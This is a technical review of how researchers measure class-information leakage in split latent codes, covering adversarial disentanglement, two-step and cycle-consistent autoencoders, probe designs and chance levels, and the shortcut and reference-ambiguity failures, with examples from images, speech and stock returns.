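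For the residual part, the largest gap from chance is 2.1 points, on the Sprites training images. On test images, the gaps are 0.9 points for Sprites, 0.1 for NORB and zero, after rounding, for the faces. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that the residual part is "agnostic to the identity information". The scores support the narrower claim that this probe found almost no information about these labels.

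### How strong the evidence is for the residual part

The faces provide the best evidence. The probe's targets were the same identities that the model had learned to separate, and it had hundreds of examples of each person. With about 5,000 test images, sampling error alone would move a chance-level score by only about half a percentage point in either direction. Swapping the residual part between faces transferred head position and lighting, so that part wasn't empty.

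The Sprites result is harder to interpret because one error rate covers several attributes. If it is an average over the seven attributes the paper lists, a 0.9-point gap could come from a 6.3-point gap on one attribute, such as hair, and none on the other six. The chance level is also uncertain. Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, found a chance error of 67% on their training characters and 56% on their test characters, whereas Mathieu and colleagues give 60.7% for both. Hadad and colleagues also noticed that images with similar residual parts in Mathieu and colleagues' paper rarely differed in hair style or color, which suggests that some of the character's identity had leaked.

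On NORB, the model learned to separate 25 toys. Identifying a toy takes 4.64 bits, but identifying its category takes only 2.32, so the probe tested for only half of the information that should have been absent from z. For example, if z recorded each toy's size rank within its category, the probe would score at chance, because the category can't be inferred from the rank. But the rank and the category together would identify the toy.

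Mathieu and colleagues used only one probe architecture. They report no linear probe, larger network or repeated runs, although Louizos and colleagues had already shown that two probes can disagree by 13 points on the same codes. The residual errors are close to chance even on the training images, so the probe hardly fitted them. We would expect this if z contained no class information, but stopping the training too early could produce the same scores.

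Mathieu and colleagues also don't specify whether the probe received the means of the residual part or random draws, although they state that they used the mean when they searched for similar images. The noise in a random draw can hide class information that the mean would reveal. Louizos and colleagues used random draws for their predictions and found that the noise helped to suppress the unwanted attribute. Anyone with access to the encoder could use the means, so a strict test for leakage should use them too.

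A positive control would have made the chance-level scores more convincing. Mathieu and colleagues also trained their model without the adversarial term and report that it failed to separate the two kinds of information. They attribute this to the decoder ignoring the residual part, which is apparently a slip, since they describe the degenerate solution as one in which the decoder ignores the class part. In that failed model, z should contain the identity. Detecting it there would have shown that the probe could recognise leakage on these datasets, but they give no probe scores for this version.

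The table does not include MNIST, the fourth dataset in the paper, which Mathieu and colleagues judged only by eye. They found the swapped images very good. When Jha and colleagues later trained this model on MNIST, a similar two-layer probe identified the digit from the residual part with 66.83% accuracy, so the near-chance scores on characters, toys and faces do not hold for every dataset.

### New characters and new toys

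The class part generalised better to new characters than to new toys. On Sprites, the probe's error on the class part was slightly lower for new characters than for the training images, at 5.2% against 5.5%. On NORB, it rose from 2.6% to 13.5%, which Mathieu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and the small number of toys. The swapped NORB images were also worse than those for the characters, especially for varied classes such as planes. These results fit the idea that the encoder needs many identities to learn what a new one might look like, although the probe's tasks on the two datasets were too different for a direct comparison.

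The probe may be another cause. It had also learned from only five toys per category, as Hadad and colleagues point out, so it could misclassify a new truck even if the encoder had represented it well.

NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' comments on the submitted version. One referee found the separation convincing overall but saw little evidence that it worked for new classes. The referee considered NORB the only real test of this, and thought the toys' style did not look well separated from their identity. No referee mentions the classification results or the faces.

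The NORB experiment is also the hardest of the three to repeat. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues give commands for training on Sprites and Extended Yale B in *Code for the paper Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations*, but state that the NORB code is not yet included.

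## Hadad and colleagues: when training and test data differ

Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2018), in *A Two-Step Disentanglement Method*, repeated the image tests of Mathieu and colleagues with a simpler model and added a test on stock returns. Their paper is the conference version of the 2017 work that reported two different chance levels for Sprites. In three of their five datasets, the test data contain characters, toys or years absent from the training data. A probe's score on such data depends on both leakage and how well the encoder and the probe generalize.

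### The two-step method

The model has a separate encoder for each part of the code, and neither adds random noise. Training has two steps:

1. Train the class encoder together with a small classifier that predicts the class from the class part, s.
2. Freeze the class encoder. Train the residual encoder and a decoder to rebuild the input from s and z, while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the class from the residual part, z.

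The adversary minimises its classification loss, L_adv. The residual encoder and the decoder minimise

L_rec − λ L_adv

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. A larger loss for the adversary lowers this total, so training favors a residual part without class information. The decoder can do without that information in z because s supplies it.

Freezing the class encoder prevents a second degenerate solution, in which all the information moves into s and z is left empty. Hadad and colleagues feared this might happen if both encoders trained together. A small encoder trained only to classify is unlikely to record pose or lighting. Mathieu and colleagues had also tried a frozen class encoder and found that their model still separated the two kinds of information but produced worse images. Their adversary received only images, whereas the one in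 the two-step method receives z itself.

Hadad and colleagues update the adversary three times for every update of the encoder and decoder, because its input keeps changing. An adversary that lags behind the encoder can make z seem to contain less information about the label than it does. If the encoder suddenly swapped the codes for threes and eights, the adversary would confidently mislabel both, and its loss would be higher than that of blind guessing. But z would still identify the digit, and a newly trained probe would detect this. The paper describes the probe for the image datasets only as "a classification algorithm".

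A first check used a small artificial dataset. Each image showed a gray rectangle on a black or white background, and the rectangle's position, one of ten, was the class. A classifier predicted the background perfectly from z, the residual part, but predicted the position with close to random accuracy. The perfect background score is a useful control because it shows that z was not empty. Only twenty different images were possible, so this check could not involve new data.

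### Results on images

As in the 2016 table, the figures are error rates.

| Dataset | Images | Error from residual part | Error from class part | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | training | 87.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| MNIST | test | 87.0% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| Sprites | training | 66.0% | 0.0% | 67% |
| Sprites | test | 58.0% | 0.0% | 56% |
| NORB | training | 78.9% | 1.1% | 80.0% |
| NORB | test | 79.2% | 15.2% | 80.0% |
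| Extended Yale B | training | 95.7% | 0.00% | 96.4% |
| Extended Yale B | test | 96.3% | 0.00% | 96.4% |

On MNIST, the residual part does leak a little. The classifier's 87% error means an accuracy of 13%, whereas always guessing "one" would score 11.35%, the share of ones among the 10,000 test images. The gap of about 1.7 points is five standard errors wide. But Fano's inequality only guarantees that the residual part holds some small amount of information about the digit, and that guaranteed minimum is less than a hundredth of a bit.

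The probe detected no leak on the test images of faces. On the training images, it did 0.7 points better than chance, but it was trained on those images and may have memorised a few. Swapping transferred lighting between faces almost perfectly and head position less well. Hadad and colleagues suspect that some head positions were missing from the training set, so the residual factors can also differ between training and test data.

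### The moving chance level on Sprites

On Sprites, the residual part's error is 66% for the 572 training characters and 58% for the 100 new ones. Chance error fell even further between the two sets, so the drop does not suggest that a leak appeared at test time.

| | Training characters | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's error | 66% | 58% |
| Chance error | 67% | 56% |
| Probe's accuracy | 34% | 42% |
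| Chance accuracy | 33% | 44% |

The probe did one point better than chance on the training characters and two points worse on the new ones, so neither figure shows a leak. If Hadad and colleagues had used the single chance error of 60.7% that Mathieu and colleagues give, the probe would have seemed five points worse than chance on the training characters and almost three points better on the new ones.

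The chance errors also show that the probe predicted a label with only a few values, such as body type, because chance error for naming one of 572 characters would be about 99.8%. The figures are consistent with a label whose most common value covers 33% of the training images and 44% of the test images. If that value is the same in both sets, a probe that always predicted it would be 11 points more accurate on the new characters than on the training characters, without using the code.

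The most common value in the test data may not be the most common in the training data, which complicates the comparison. Suppose three values make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the training data, but 30%, 50% and 20% of the test data. A probe that learned nothing from the code would always predict the first value and score 30% on the test data, while always predicting the second would score 50%. A probe that scores 42% beats the 30% baseline, but this does not prove leakage, because guesses unrelated to the code can score anywhere from 20% to 50%.

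Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so with K classes, guesses unrelated to the code score 1/K on average, however common each class is. Hadad and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy.

Chance levels also differ between datasets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes an attribute, such as a person's gender, from codes of text and then trains three kinds of new probe to recover it. The best probe scores on the three datasets were 56.8%, 57.3% and 64.1%, while always giving the most common answer would score 53.7%, 50.1% and 63.1%. The third dataset therefore has the highest score but the smallest gap above chance, at one point. The second has the largest gap, at 7.2 points.

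An experiment can also keep the chance level fixed by design. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) studies directions that represent a concept in the internal states of language models. In the training data, the surroundings of each example strongly predict its label. In the test data, that relation is weakened, removed or reversed, but the label frequencies stay the same, so they cannot cause a change in accuracy.

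The same kind of shift affects a leakage test. If trucks mostly appear against dark backgrounds in the training images, a residual part that correctly records the background will help a probe predict "truck". The probe's score will drop on test images with mixed backgrounds, even though the encoder treats both sets the same way.

### When the class part transfers badly

On NORB, the class part's error rose from 1.1% on the 25 training toys to 15.2% on 25 new ones. Hadad and colleagues, too, attribute this rise to the small number of training toys. The residual part's error barely changed, from 78.9% to 79.2%, where chance is 80%. Each toy accounts for 4% of the test images, so the difference from chance could come from a single toy that the probe happened to classify well.

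The near-chance score is weak evidence that the residual parts of new toys contain no class information. The adversary pushed the encoder to remove whatever distinguished the 25 training toys. If one of the training trucks had a long trailer, the encoder would learn to keep trailers out of z, but it might not keep out the crane on a new truck, because no training toy had one.

The probe could easily miss this kind of leak. It was trained on the residual parts of the old toys, which contained almost nothing that helped predict the category, so it would probably perform near chance on the new toys too, whatever their residual parts contained.

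As in the 2016 experiment, the class part's 15.2% error could come from the encoder or from the probe. Training a fresh probe on class parts from the new toys would help distinguish the two. An error close to 1% on other images of those toys would mean that the class part contained the information and the original probe had failed to extract it.

### How test data can differ

New toys are one of several ways test data can differ from training data. These differences often occur together, as on Sprites, where both the characters and the label frequencies changed.

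| What changes | Example | Can the original probe produce a meaningful score? |
|---|---|---|
| New samples of known classes | new photographs of the same 28 people | Yes |
| New instances of known categories | new toys in five known categories | Yes for the category, but not for the individual toy |
| Wholly new classes | speakers who are absent from training | Only for a label that old and new classes share, such as gender |
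| Class frequencies | the Sprites label | Yes, with a chance level for the test data |
| Domain | real photographs after training on simulated ones | Yes if the labels stay the same, but a low score is hard to interpret |

In a new domain, the encoder and the probe can each fail. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) separated the two kinds of failure. They trained 1,080 VAEs on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube in one of eight colors. They then trained predictors to read factors such as the cube's position from the codes.

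In some tests, the predictors were trained on only some of the eight colors and tested on the others. The encoder was trained on all eight, so the colors were new only to the predictor. Other tests used images with four colors that were not in the encoder's training data, or real photographs of the robot.

Codes that separated the factors well gave lower errors when the test data was new only to the predictor, especially with predictors built from decision trees. The relation was weaker for colors new to the encoder, and minor at best for real photographs. Adding noise to the encoder's training images reduced errors on data new to the encoder, but had no effect when the data was new only to the predictor.

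The experiment is also a warning for leakage tests, even though these codes are not split in two and the predictors were used to find information that the codes were supposed to contain. Good separation on data the encoder was trained on is weak evidence of good separation on other data.

### Three designs for the probe

A leakage test can combine old and new data in three ways. Here, old data means the data that the encoder learned from.

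| Design | Probe learns from | Probe is scored on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old/old | codes of old data | codes of other old data | class information left in the data used for training |
| Old/new | codes of old data | codes of new data | whether a rule learned on old codes still works |
| New/new | codes of some new data | codes of the remaining new data | class information in the codes of new data |

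Mathieu and colleagues and Hadad and colleagues both use the old/new design for their test scores on images. This design can miss a strong leak. Suppose, for example, that the classes are trucks and cars, and the residual part consists of two signs, u and v, each plus or minus. The table gives the number of vehicles with a plus.

| Vehicles | u is plus | v is plus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 old trucks | 90 | 50 |
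| 100 old cars | 10 | 50 |
| 100 new trucks | 50 | 90 |
| 100 new cars | 50 | 10 |

A probe trained on the old codes learns to predict "truck" when u is plus and does not use v. In the old/old design, it is correct 90% of the time. In the old/new design, it correctly classifies 50 of the new trucks and 50 of the new cars, or 100 out of 200, which is chance. A fresh probe in the new/new design learns to use v and is correct 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the new residual parts contain at least 0.53 bits of a possible 1 bit about the class.

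Suppose that training had removed the class from the old codes entirely, so that u was plus for 50 old trucks and 50 old cars. The old/old and old/new designs would both give 50%, and only the new/new design would detect the leak. The NORB scores are compatible with both this situation and a clean split.

An old/new score can also fall far below chance. If u were plus for 10 new trucks and 90 new cars, the old probe would score 10%. That is as strong a sign of leakage as 90%, because reversing the probe's answers would raise the score to 90%.

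The new/new design needs labels for the new data, but it can handle classes that are absent from training. On NORB, a fresh probe could predict the toy's identity, with one output for each of the 25 new toys and a chance accuracy of 4%. This would be a more direct test than predicting the category, because the model was trained to keep the identity of individual toys out of z. Two cameras photographed each toy in each position, so both pictures of a scene should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by matching near-duplicates.

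For a new/new probe that predicts the category, the data can be split by image or by toy. If images of the same toy appear on both sides, the probe may identify the toy and predict the category it learned for that toy. If all images of a toy are on one side, the probe can succeed only by using something that different trucks have in common. Both kinds of success reveal leakage, but the first can occur even if z contains nothing that trucks share.

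The right design also depends on who might misuse the code. Someone with labelled recordings of the people they want to identify can train a new/new probe, so a company that promises to hide its customers' identities should not rely on an old/new score alone. Later experiments on text and speech include both retrained attackers and probes that fail on new samples.

### Stock returns and labels that no longer exist

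Hadad and colleagues also applied their method to daily returns of stocks on three American exchanges. They started from a simple model in which a stock's return combines a market-wide movement with one specific to the stock. They wanted to put the market's behavior in the class part and everything specific to the stock in the residual part.

Hadad and colleagues had no label for market behavior, so they treated each quarter from 1976 to 2009 as a separate class, because all stocks in a quarter are exposed to the same market. This gave 136 classes. The network's input was a stock's returns on the first 50 trading days of a quarter and the market's returns on the same days. The paper also mentions simulated financial data, but gives results only for real stocks.

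The test years were 2010 to 2016. A probe trained on the old quarters has no output for the spring of 2013, so any answer it gave would be wrong. This is the most extreme case of wholly new classes, because no old quarter can recur.

Hadad and colleagues therefore used indirect measures. To check the class part, they extracted its main direction of variation and compared it with the market's average return in the test period. The correlation was 0.55, so the class part carried some information about markets that were not in the training data.

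They then used logistic regression to predict four properties of individual stocks from each part of the code. The first was β, which measures how strongly a stock moves with the market. If β is 2, a 1% rise in the market tends to go with a 2% rise in the stock. The second was ρ, the correlation between the stock and the market over the past year. The other two were the stock's volatility, or how widely its price swings, on the next day and over the next five days. Each property had four levels, so the nominal chance accuracy was 25%.

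| Property | Residual part | Class part | Raw returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| ρ | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| Next-day volatility | 31% | 25% | 25% |
| Five-day volatility | 39% | 26% | 25% |

With the model of Mathieu and colleagues, the residual part scored 30% to 34% on these properties, and the class part scored 27% to 30%. The two-step method was therefore somewhat better on this measure at keeping stock-specific information in the residual part.

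In a final test, Hadad and colleagues used the volatility predictions to trade options. The strategy was to buy options on the ten stocks whose predicted volatility most exceeded their recent volatility, sell options on the ten at the other extreme, and close every position the next day. The average return was 3.1% with predictions from the residual part, 2.4% with those from the class part and 2.6% with those from the raw returns. They call the strategy unrealistic because it ignores trading costs, and use it only to compare the codes.

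These measures test whether stock-specific information has stayed out of the class part and whether the residual part is useful. None of them tests whether market information remains in the residual part, although the adversary was there to remove it.

Even the evidence about the class part is weaker than it looks. The encoders compute both parts from the raw returns, so the raw returns must contain at least as much information about β as either part does. But logistic regression scored only 26% on the raw returns, probably because β depends on products of the stock's and the market's returns and volatility depends on squared returns, and a linear probe can't compute either. The class part's 26% could have the same cause, and a nonlinear probe might score much higher.

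The chance accuracy of 25% is another weak point, because it is correct only if the four levels are equally common in the test data. For five-day volatility, the residual part scored 49% on the AMEX exchange and 36% on Nasdaq. If Hadad and colleagues set the levels across all stocks, one level could easily be more common on AMEX than elsewhere, which would raise chance accuracy there above 25%.

A new/new probe could have tested the residual part directly. It could learn to identify which of the 28 quarters from 2010 to 2016 a residual part came from, using some stocks for training and others for testing. Chance accuracy would be about 3.6%. An old/new probe could instead predict a label that old and new quarters share, such as whether the market rose or fell.

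Such a test should also examine many stocks together. If each residual part contained a trace of the market's movement one-twentieth the size of the stock's own movements, a probe that reads one stock at a time would find almost nothing. But averaging 1,000 stocks shrinks the independent movements by a factor of about 32 and leaves the shared trace unchanged, so the trace becomes about 1.6 times as large as what remains of the independent movements.

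### Asking whether two items share a class

For new classes, a probe can also predict whether two items belong to the same class, which doesn't require a name for the class. Speech researchers have long used this test, called speaker verification, to check whether two recordings come from the same person.

Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, applied it to both parts of a split code. Their model encodes each stretch of speech as one vector that stays constant, which should describe the speaker, and a series of vectors that change over time, which should describe the words. The speaker is the class here, so the constant vector is the class part and the changing vectors are the residual part.

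They compared recordings by the cosine similarity of their codes, which is high if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Two recordings count as coming from the same speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more true matches and accepts fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent. It is 0% for perfect recognition and 50% for blind guessing.

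The test set had 24 speakers and 18,336 pairs of recordings. Eight recordings per speaker, or 192 in total, would give that many pairs, and only 672 of them would come from the same speaker. Always answering "different" would therefore be right more than 96% of the time. The equal error rate isn't distorted by this imbalance, because it uses separate error rates for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs.

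Li and Mandt found error rates of about 5% for the class part and between 17% and 19% for the residual part. They took the residual part's higher error as a sign of successful separation. But guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the residual part still revealed a great deal about the speaker.

More recent models do better. In *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification*, Chazaridis, Belal and colleagues (2026) report an error of 3.90% for the class part and 45.8% for the residual part on 24 speakers from the same collection, none of whom were in the training data. For the four earlier models in their comparison, the residual part's error was between 17.84% and 38.83%. On a larger test set with almost seven times as many speakers, their model's residual part averaged 45.94%, so the result did not depend on a few easy voices.

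Researchers often combine the two error rates into one figure. *Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element* (2024) measures leakage by subtracting the class part's error from the residual part's error, and *DiffSDA* (2025) reports a gap of 42.29 points on the same collection of speech. A gap that large is informative because the residual error must be at least 42.29%. A gap of 30 points is ambiguous because the class and residual errors could be 1% and 31%, or 18% and 48%, and the residual part leaks much more in the first case.

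Cosine similarity is also a weak probe because it isn't trained, so it cannot learn which coordinates matter. If one coordinate out of 64 identified the speaker and the other 63 varied with the words, the similarity would mostly reflect the words. A stronger test would be to train a network on pairs from some of the new speakers and score it on pairs from the others.

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, did use a trained comparison, and their results show how much the choice of test can matter. They trained a speech recognition encoder against an adversary that tried to identify 251 known speakers. The encoder produces a single code for transcription, so the whole code serves as the residual part. The table compares the original encoder with versions trained at two adversarial weights.

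| Adversarial weight | Accuracy on 251 known speakers | Equal error rate on new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Adversarial training seemed to remove most of the speaker's identity when the codes were tested on known speakers. But on 29 new speakers, the error rate went down, so the new codes made it slightly easier to tell people apart. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too weak or trained on too few speakers.

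However, the two columns differ in more than the speakers. The accuracy for the known speakers comes from the adversary, which was trained somewhat further after the encoder was frozen. For the new speakers, Srivastava and colleagues trained a separate recognition system on codes from hundreds of thousands of recordings. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a stronger attacker rather than a failure to generalise. A fresh probe of the same kind on the known speakers would have helped separate the two explanations.

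### Retrieval

Mathieu and colleagues used retrieval, a nearest-neighbor search that needs no class names or training. Hadad and colleagues used it on Sprites and found that neighbors in the class part showed the same character and neighbors in the residual part showed the same pose, but they too judged the results by eye.

Counting how often neighbors share a class would turn this into a numerical test. With 100 new characters and equally many images of each, a randomly chosen neighbor would show the same character about 1% of the time. If the nearest neighbor in the residual part did so 20% of the time, the leak would be obvious, even without a probe trained on those characters.

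The search has to exclude items that are similar for other reasons. Two recordings made in the same room on the same day often come from the same speaker, but their residual parts may be similar because of the background noise, so a match between them does not show that the residual part describes the voice. Searching only among recordings from other sessions removes this problem.

Retrieval, like cosine similarity, uses a fixed distance measure, so large pose coordinates can hide a small one that identifies the character. A match rate well above chance is good evidence of leakage, but a rate at chance is weaker evidence of separation than a chance-level score from a well-trained new/new probe.

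## Cycle-consistent autoencoders: leaked information that the decoder ignores

A probe can detect class information in the residual part of a code, but it cannot show whether the decoder uses that information. For example, in one model that Jha and colleagues tested, a probe identified handwritten digits from the residual part with 96% accuracy, yet swapping parts between images still produced the right digits. They compared two earlier models with their own, which trains the encoder directly to keep class information out of the residual part.

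### The forward and reverse cycles

Cycle consistency requires that a transformation followed by its inverse lead back to the starting point. For example, translating a sentence into French and back should return the original sentence. Jha and colleagues apply this requirement to an autoencoder in both directions. The forward cycle goes from image to code and back to an image, and the reverse cycle goes from code to image and back to a code. Their encoder has the same two outputs, s and z, as the encoder of Mathieu and colleagues.

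The forward cycle takes two images of the same class, x1 and x2, and exchanges their class parts. The decoder has to rebuild x1 from z1 and s2, and x2 from z2 and s1. This only requires knowing which images share a class, whereas Mathieu and colleagues also need the class label itself, because their discriminator takes it as an input. Even with the exchange, the forward cycle permits the degenerate solution.

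Jha and colleagues added the reverse cycle to prevent this. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random residual vector z from the standard normal distribution.
2. Take the class parts s1 and s2 of two randomly chosen images, which may show different classes.
3. Decode z once with s1 and once with s2. On MNIST, this should give two digits in the same handwriting.
4. Encode both new images and compare their residual parts.

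The loss is the average distance between the two residual parts:

L_reverse = E ‖f_z(Dec(z, s1)) − f_z(Dec(z, s2))‖₁

Here f_z is the encoder's residual output, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Suppose the residual part has two coordinates, the slant and a tenth of the digit's value. A 3 and a 7 that both have a slant of 0.4 would have the residual parts (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). The distance between them is 0.4, all of it due to the digit. The encoder can reduce the loss to zero by not recording the digit in z.

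Cycle methods usually compare the result with the starting point, here the original z. Jha and colleagues instead compare the two re-encoded vectors with each other, because a VAE's encoder does not necessarily map an image back to the vector that produced it. They found this version easier to minimise and better at separating the two kinds of information.

Training alternates between the two losses. The forward loss updates both the encoder and the decoder, but the reverse loss updates only the encoder. If the reverse loss also updated the decoder, the decoder could lower it by producing the same image for every class part, which is the degenerate solution.

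The reverse loss alone does not exclude the degenerate solution. If the decoder ignores s, step 3 produces two identical images and the loss is zero. However, the KL term favors a proper split because it applies only to z. Moving the digit from z to s can reduce the penalty by up to 3.32 bits per image without worsening the reconstruction. Once the decoder draws different digits for s1 and s2, the reverse loss pushes the encoder to drop the digit from z.

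### Results on three datasets

Jha and colleagues trained separate two-layer probes on the class part and the residual part of three models: their own, that of Mathieu and colleagues, and that of Szabó and colleagues. They repeated the comparison with larger codes. The table gives the probes' test accuracy on the residual part, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Numbers in residual / class part | Szabó and colleagues | Mathieu and colleagues | Jha and colleagues |
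|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 16 | 96.08% | 66.83% | 17.56% |
| MNIST | 64 / 64 | 98.14% | 72.20% | 26.55% |
| 2D Sprites | 512 / 64 | 99.63% | 11.98% | 11.47% |
| 2D Sprites | 1,024 / 512 | 99.65% | 12.25% | 11.61% |
| LineMod | 64 / 256 | 100.0% | 89.17% | 57.17% |
| LineMod | 256 / 512 | 99.97% | 86.46% | 57.70% |

The class parts all scored between 96.75% and 100%, so these scores hardly distinguish the models. With the larger MNIST codes, the residual part of Szabó and colleagues' model was slightly more informative than its class part, which scored 98.05%.

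The Sprites collection used here had 480 game characters in 298 poses each. The training, validation and test sets contained different characters (320, 80 and 80), so the probe must have predicted a broader label shared across the sets. If that label had ten equally common values, chance would be 10%, close to the scores of both the cycle-consistent model and Mathieu and colleagues' model. With only 80 test characters, a gap of one or two points would be weak evidence of a leak. But as with the toys in NORB, a chance-level score on a broader label would not rule out a leak of information about individual characters.

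LineMod consists of computer-rendered images of 15 objects. The test set has 300 images of each, so chance accuracy is 6.7%. The cycle-consistent model leaks least, but a classifier can still identify the object from the residual part of the code 57% of the time, which implies that this part contains at least 1.29 of the 3.91 bits needed to identify it. Some of the leak might arise because the reverse cycle trains the encoder to remove class information from images the decoder generated, and the encoder may do this less well on the dataset's sharper images.

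Jha and colleagues describe their model as robust to the size of the code. The results on Sprites and LineMod fit that description, since larger codes changed the residual part's score by less than a point, but on MNIST the score rose by nine points. Both parts of the code grew at the same time, so the table cannot show which caused the increase.

A small residual part did not prevent leakage in the model of Szabó and colleagues, where a classifier probe reached 96% accuracy from 16 numbers. Their model is an ordinary autoencoder that adds no noise to the code. Gabbay and Hoshen point out that a single continuous number without noise can in principle store unlimited information, although a decoder can extract only some of it.

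The other two models add noise to z and penalize information in it. On Sprites, the noise and penalty may account for nearly all the improvement, since the model of Mathieu and colleagues scores almost as low without a reverse cycle. On MNIST and LineMod, the cycle-consistent model does much better than theirs. Jha and colleagues credit the reverse cycle, but the models also differ in other ways, such as the use of a discriminator. Training the cycle-consistent model with and without its reverse loss would test the effect of the reverse cycle more directly.

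Plots of the codes can fail to show such differences. Jha and colleagues displayed the MNIST residual parts using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The codes from Szabó and colleagues' model clustered clearly by digit. The plots for the other two models looked about equally mixed, although the probe's accuracy differed between them by more than 45 percentage points at either code size.

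### Why the swapped images look right

The decoder in Szabó and colleagues' model draws a 3 when given the class part of a 3 and the residual part of a 7, so the solution is not degenerate. Szabó and colleagues had already reported good swaps on MNIST with the same code sizes (64 and 64) at which Jha and colleagues' probe reached 98.14%.

Jha and colleagues conjecture that the decoder learns to ignore the class information in the residual part. The adversarial loss updates the decoder and the encoder together, and a change in the decoder alone can be enough to correct the images, which leaves the encoder with little training signal to remove the leak.

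A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the encoder stores the digit's value in both parts, as d_s in the class part and d_z in the residual part, and the decoder draws the digit

a·d_s + b·d_z

In an ordinary reconstruction, d_s and d_z are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 work. The solution with a = 0 and b = 1 is degenerate, and a swapped image shows the digit from the residual part. The discriminator can reject such images, so training moves the decoder towards a = 1 and b = 0. The swapped images are then correct, but by the chain rule, the gradient that reaches d_z through the decoder is proportional to b. When b is zero, the encoder receives no signal to change d_z, and the digit stays in the residual part.

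The reverse cycle still works here because it compares residual parts directly. Given the class parts of a 3 and a 7, the decoder draws a 3 and a 7. The encoder then stores d_z = 3 for the first and d_z = 7 for the second, so the loss is 4 even though b is zero.

The conjecture is plausible, but the only evidence that the decoder ignores the leak is a grid of example images. A stronger test would use a separate classifier to label many swapped images. Bach and colleagues did this with a different model and found that 96.5% of swapped digits matched the residual part, so decoders do not always ignore a leak.

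### The shortcut problem

Szabó and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect correct swaps. To prevent the degenerate solution, which they call the shortcut problem, they give their discriminator pairs of images. In their main example, the class is the type of car and the residual part should hold the viewpoint. A real pair is two pictures of the same type of car from different viewpoints. A fake pair is one real picture and a swapped image that combines the class part of that picture with the residual part of an unrelated one.

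If training succeeds completely, fake pairs have the same distribution as real ones. Real pairs never show two different types of car, so fake pairs cannot either. The unrelated picture contains no information about which type of car the pair should show, so the decoder must take that from the class part. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training made the swaps work equally well with residual parts of 2, 16 and 128 numbers.

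The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and training that finds the best possible solution. It also concerns only the decoder's output image. The residual part may still contain a complete description of the car, provided the decoder does not use it to determine the car's type. The probe results of Jha and colleagues are therefore compatible with the proof.

Szabó and colleagues' own measurements could not reveal such a leak. They used nearest-neighbor searches to test whether the residual part predicted the viewpoint and whether the class part predicted the type of car, but they did not test whether the residual part predicted the type of car.

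### The reference ambiguity

Szabó and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur even when the residual part reveals nothing about the class. Suppose the encoder records the viewpoint of two types of car, A and B, as an angle. It records the true angle for car A but reverses the sign for car B.

| Car | True angle | Angle in the residual part |
|---|---|---|
| A | +30° | +30° |
| A | −30° | −30° |
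| B | +30° | −30° |
| B | −30° | +30° |

The decoder can read the type of car from the class part and apply the matching rule, so every reconstruction is correct. But in a swap that takes the residual part from a picture of car A at +30° and the class part from car B, the decoder wrongly draws car B at −30°. This is the reference ambiguity, in which the meaning of the residual part depends on the class.

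Adversarial training does not solve the problem, because the swapped image is a realistic picture of the right car. The reverse cycle does not solve it either. The decoder turns +30° into an image of car A at +30° or car B at −30°, and the encoder maps both images back to +30°, so the reverse loss is zero.

A class probe on the residual part can miss the problem too. If both cars appear equally often at every angle, the recorded angles have the same distribution for both, and the probe scores at chance. In *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues prove that labels showing only which images share a class cannot rule out this kind of solution. In their construction, the encoder treats the classes differently even though the residual part is statistically independent of the class.

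Viewpoint labels would reveal the ambiguity, because a probe trained to predict the angle from the residual parts of car A's codes would predict mirrored angles for car B.

The ambiguity is less common in practice than the proof might suggest. Szabó and colleagues did not see it on MNIST, Sprites, faces, birds, motorcycles or cars on a white background. It did appear with chairs, some of which came out flipped, and with boats, where viewpoints transferred correctly between large boats but not from large boats to thinner ones. It also appeared when they placed the cars in front of varied photographs, although most viewpoints still transferred correctly. They suggest that more complex data makes the ambiguity more likely.

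Jha and colleagues saw a related problem on LineMod. The objects have no common frame of reference, so a duck and a cat seen from the same nominal viewpoint may face different directions. Swapping their residual parts did not simply transfer the viewpoint. If the residual part describes orientation differently for each object, this could also help explain the high probe accuracy on LineMod.

A swap test and a class probe therefore detect different problems:

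| Problem | Swapped image | Class probe on the residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | wrong class | high accuracy |
| Leak that the decoder does not use | right class | high accuracy |
| Reference ambiguity | right class, wrong viewpoint | possibly at chance |

### Leakage filtering

Ridgeway and Mozer considered it difficult to obtain perfectly separate codes from class labels alone, so they allowed some leakage and trained the decoder not to use any information that ended up in the wrong part. They call this leakage filtering.

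Their class encoder is a separate network, which they train first and then freeze. It places images of the same class close together. The rest of the model then has to satisfy two requirements:

- When the decoder combines the class part of one 3 with the residual part of another 3, the result should match the image that supplied the residual part. A mismatch suggests that the decoder took the slant or some other stylistic detail from the class part.
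- When the decoder combines the class part of a 3 with the residual part of a 7, the class encoder should place the result close to the 3 and far from the 7. Otherwise, the decoder has probably taken the digit from the residual part.

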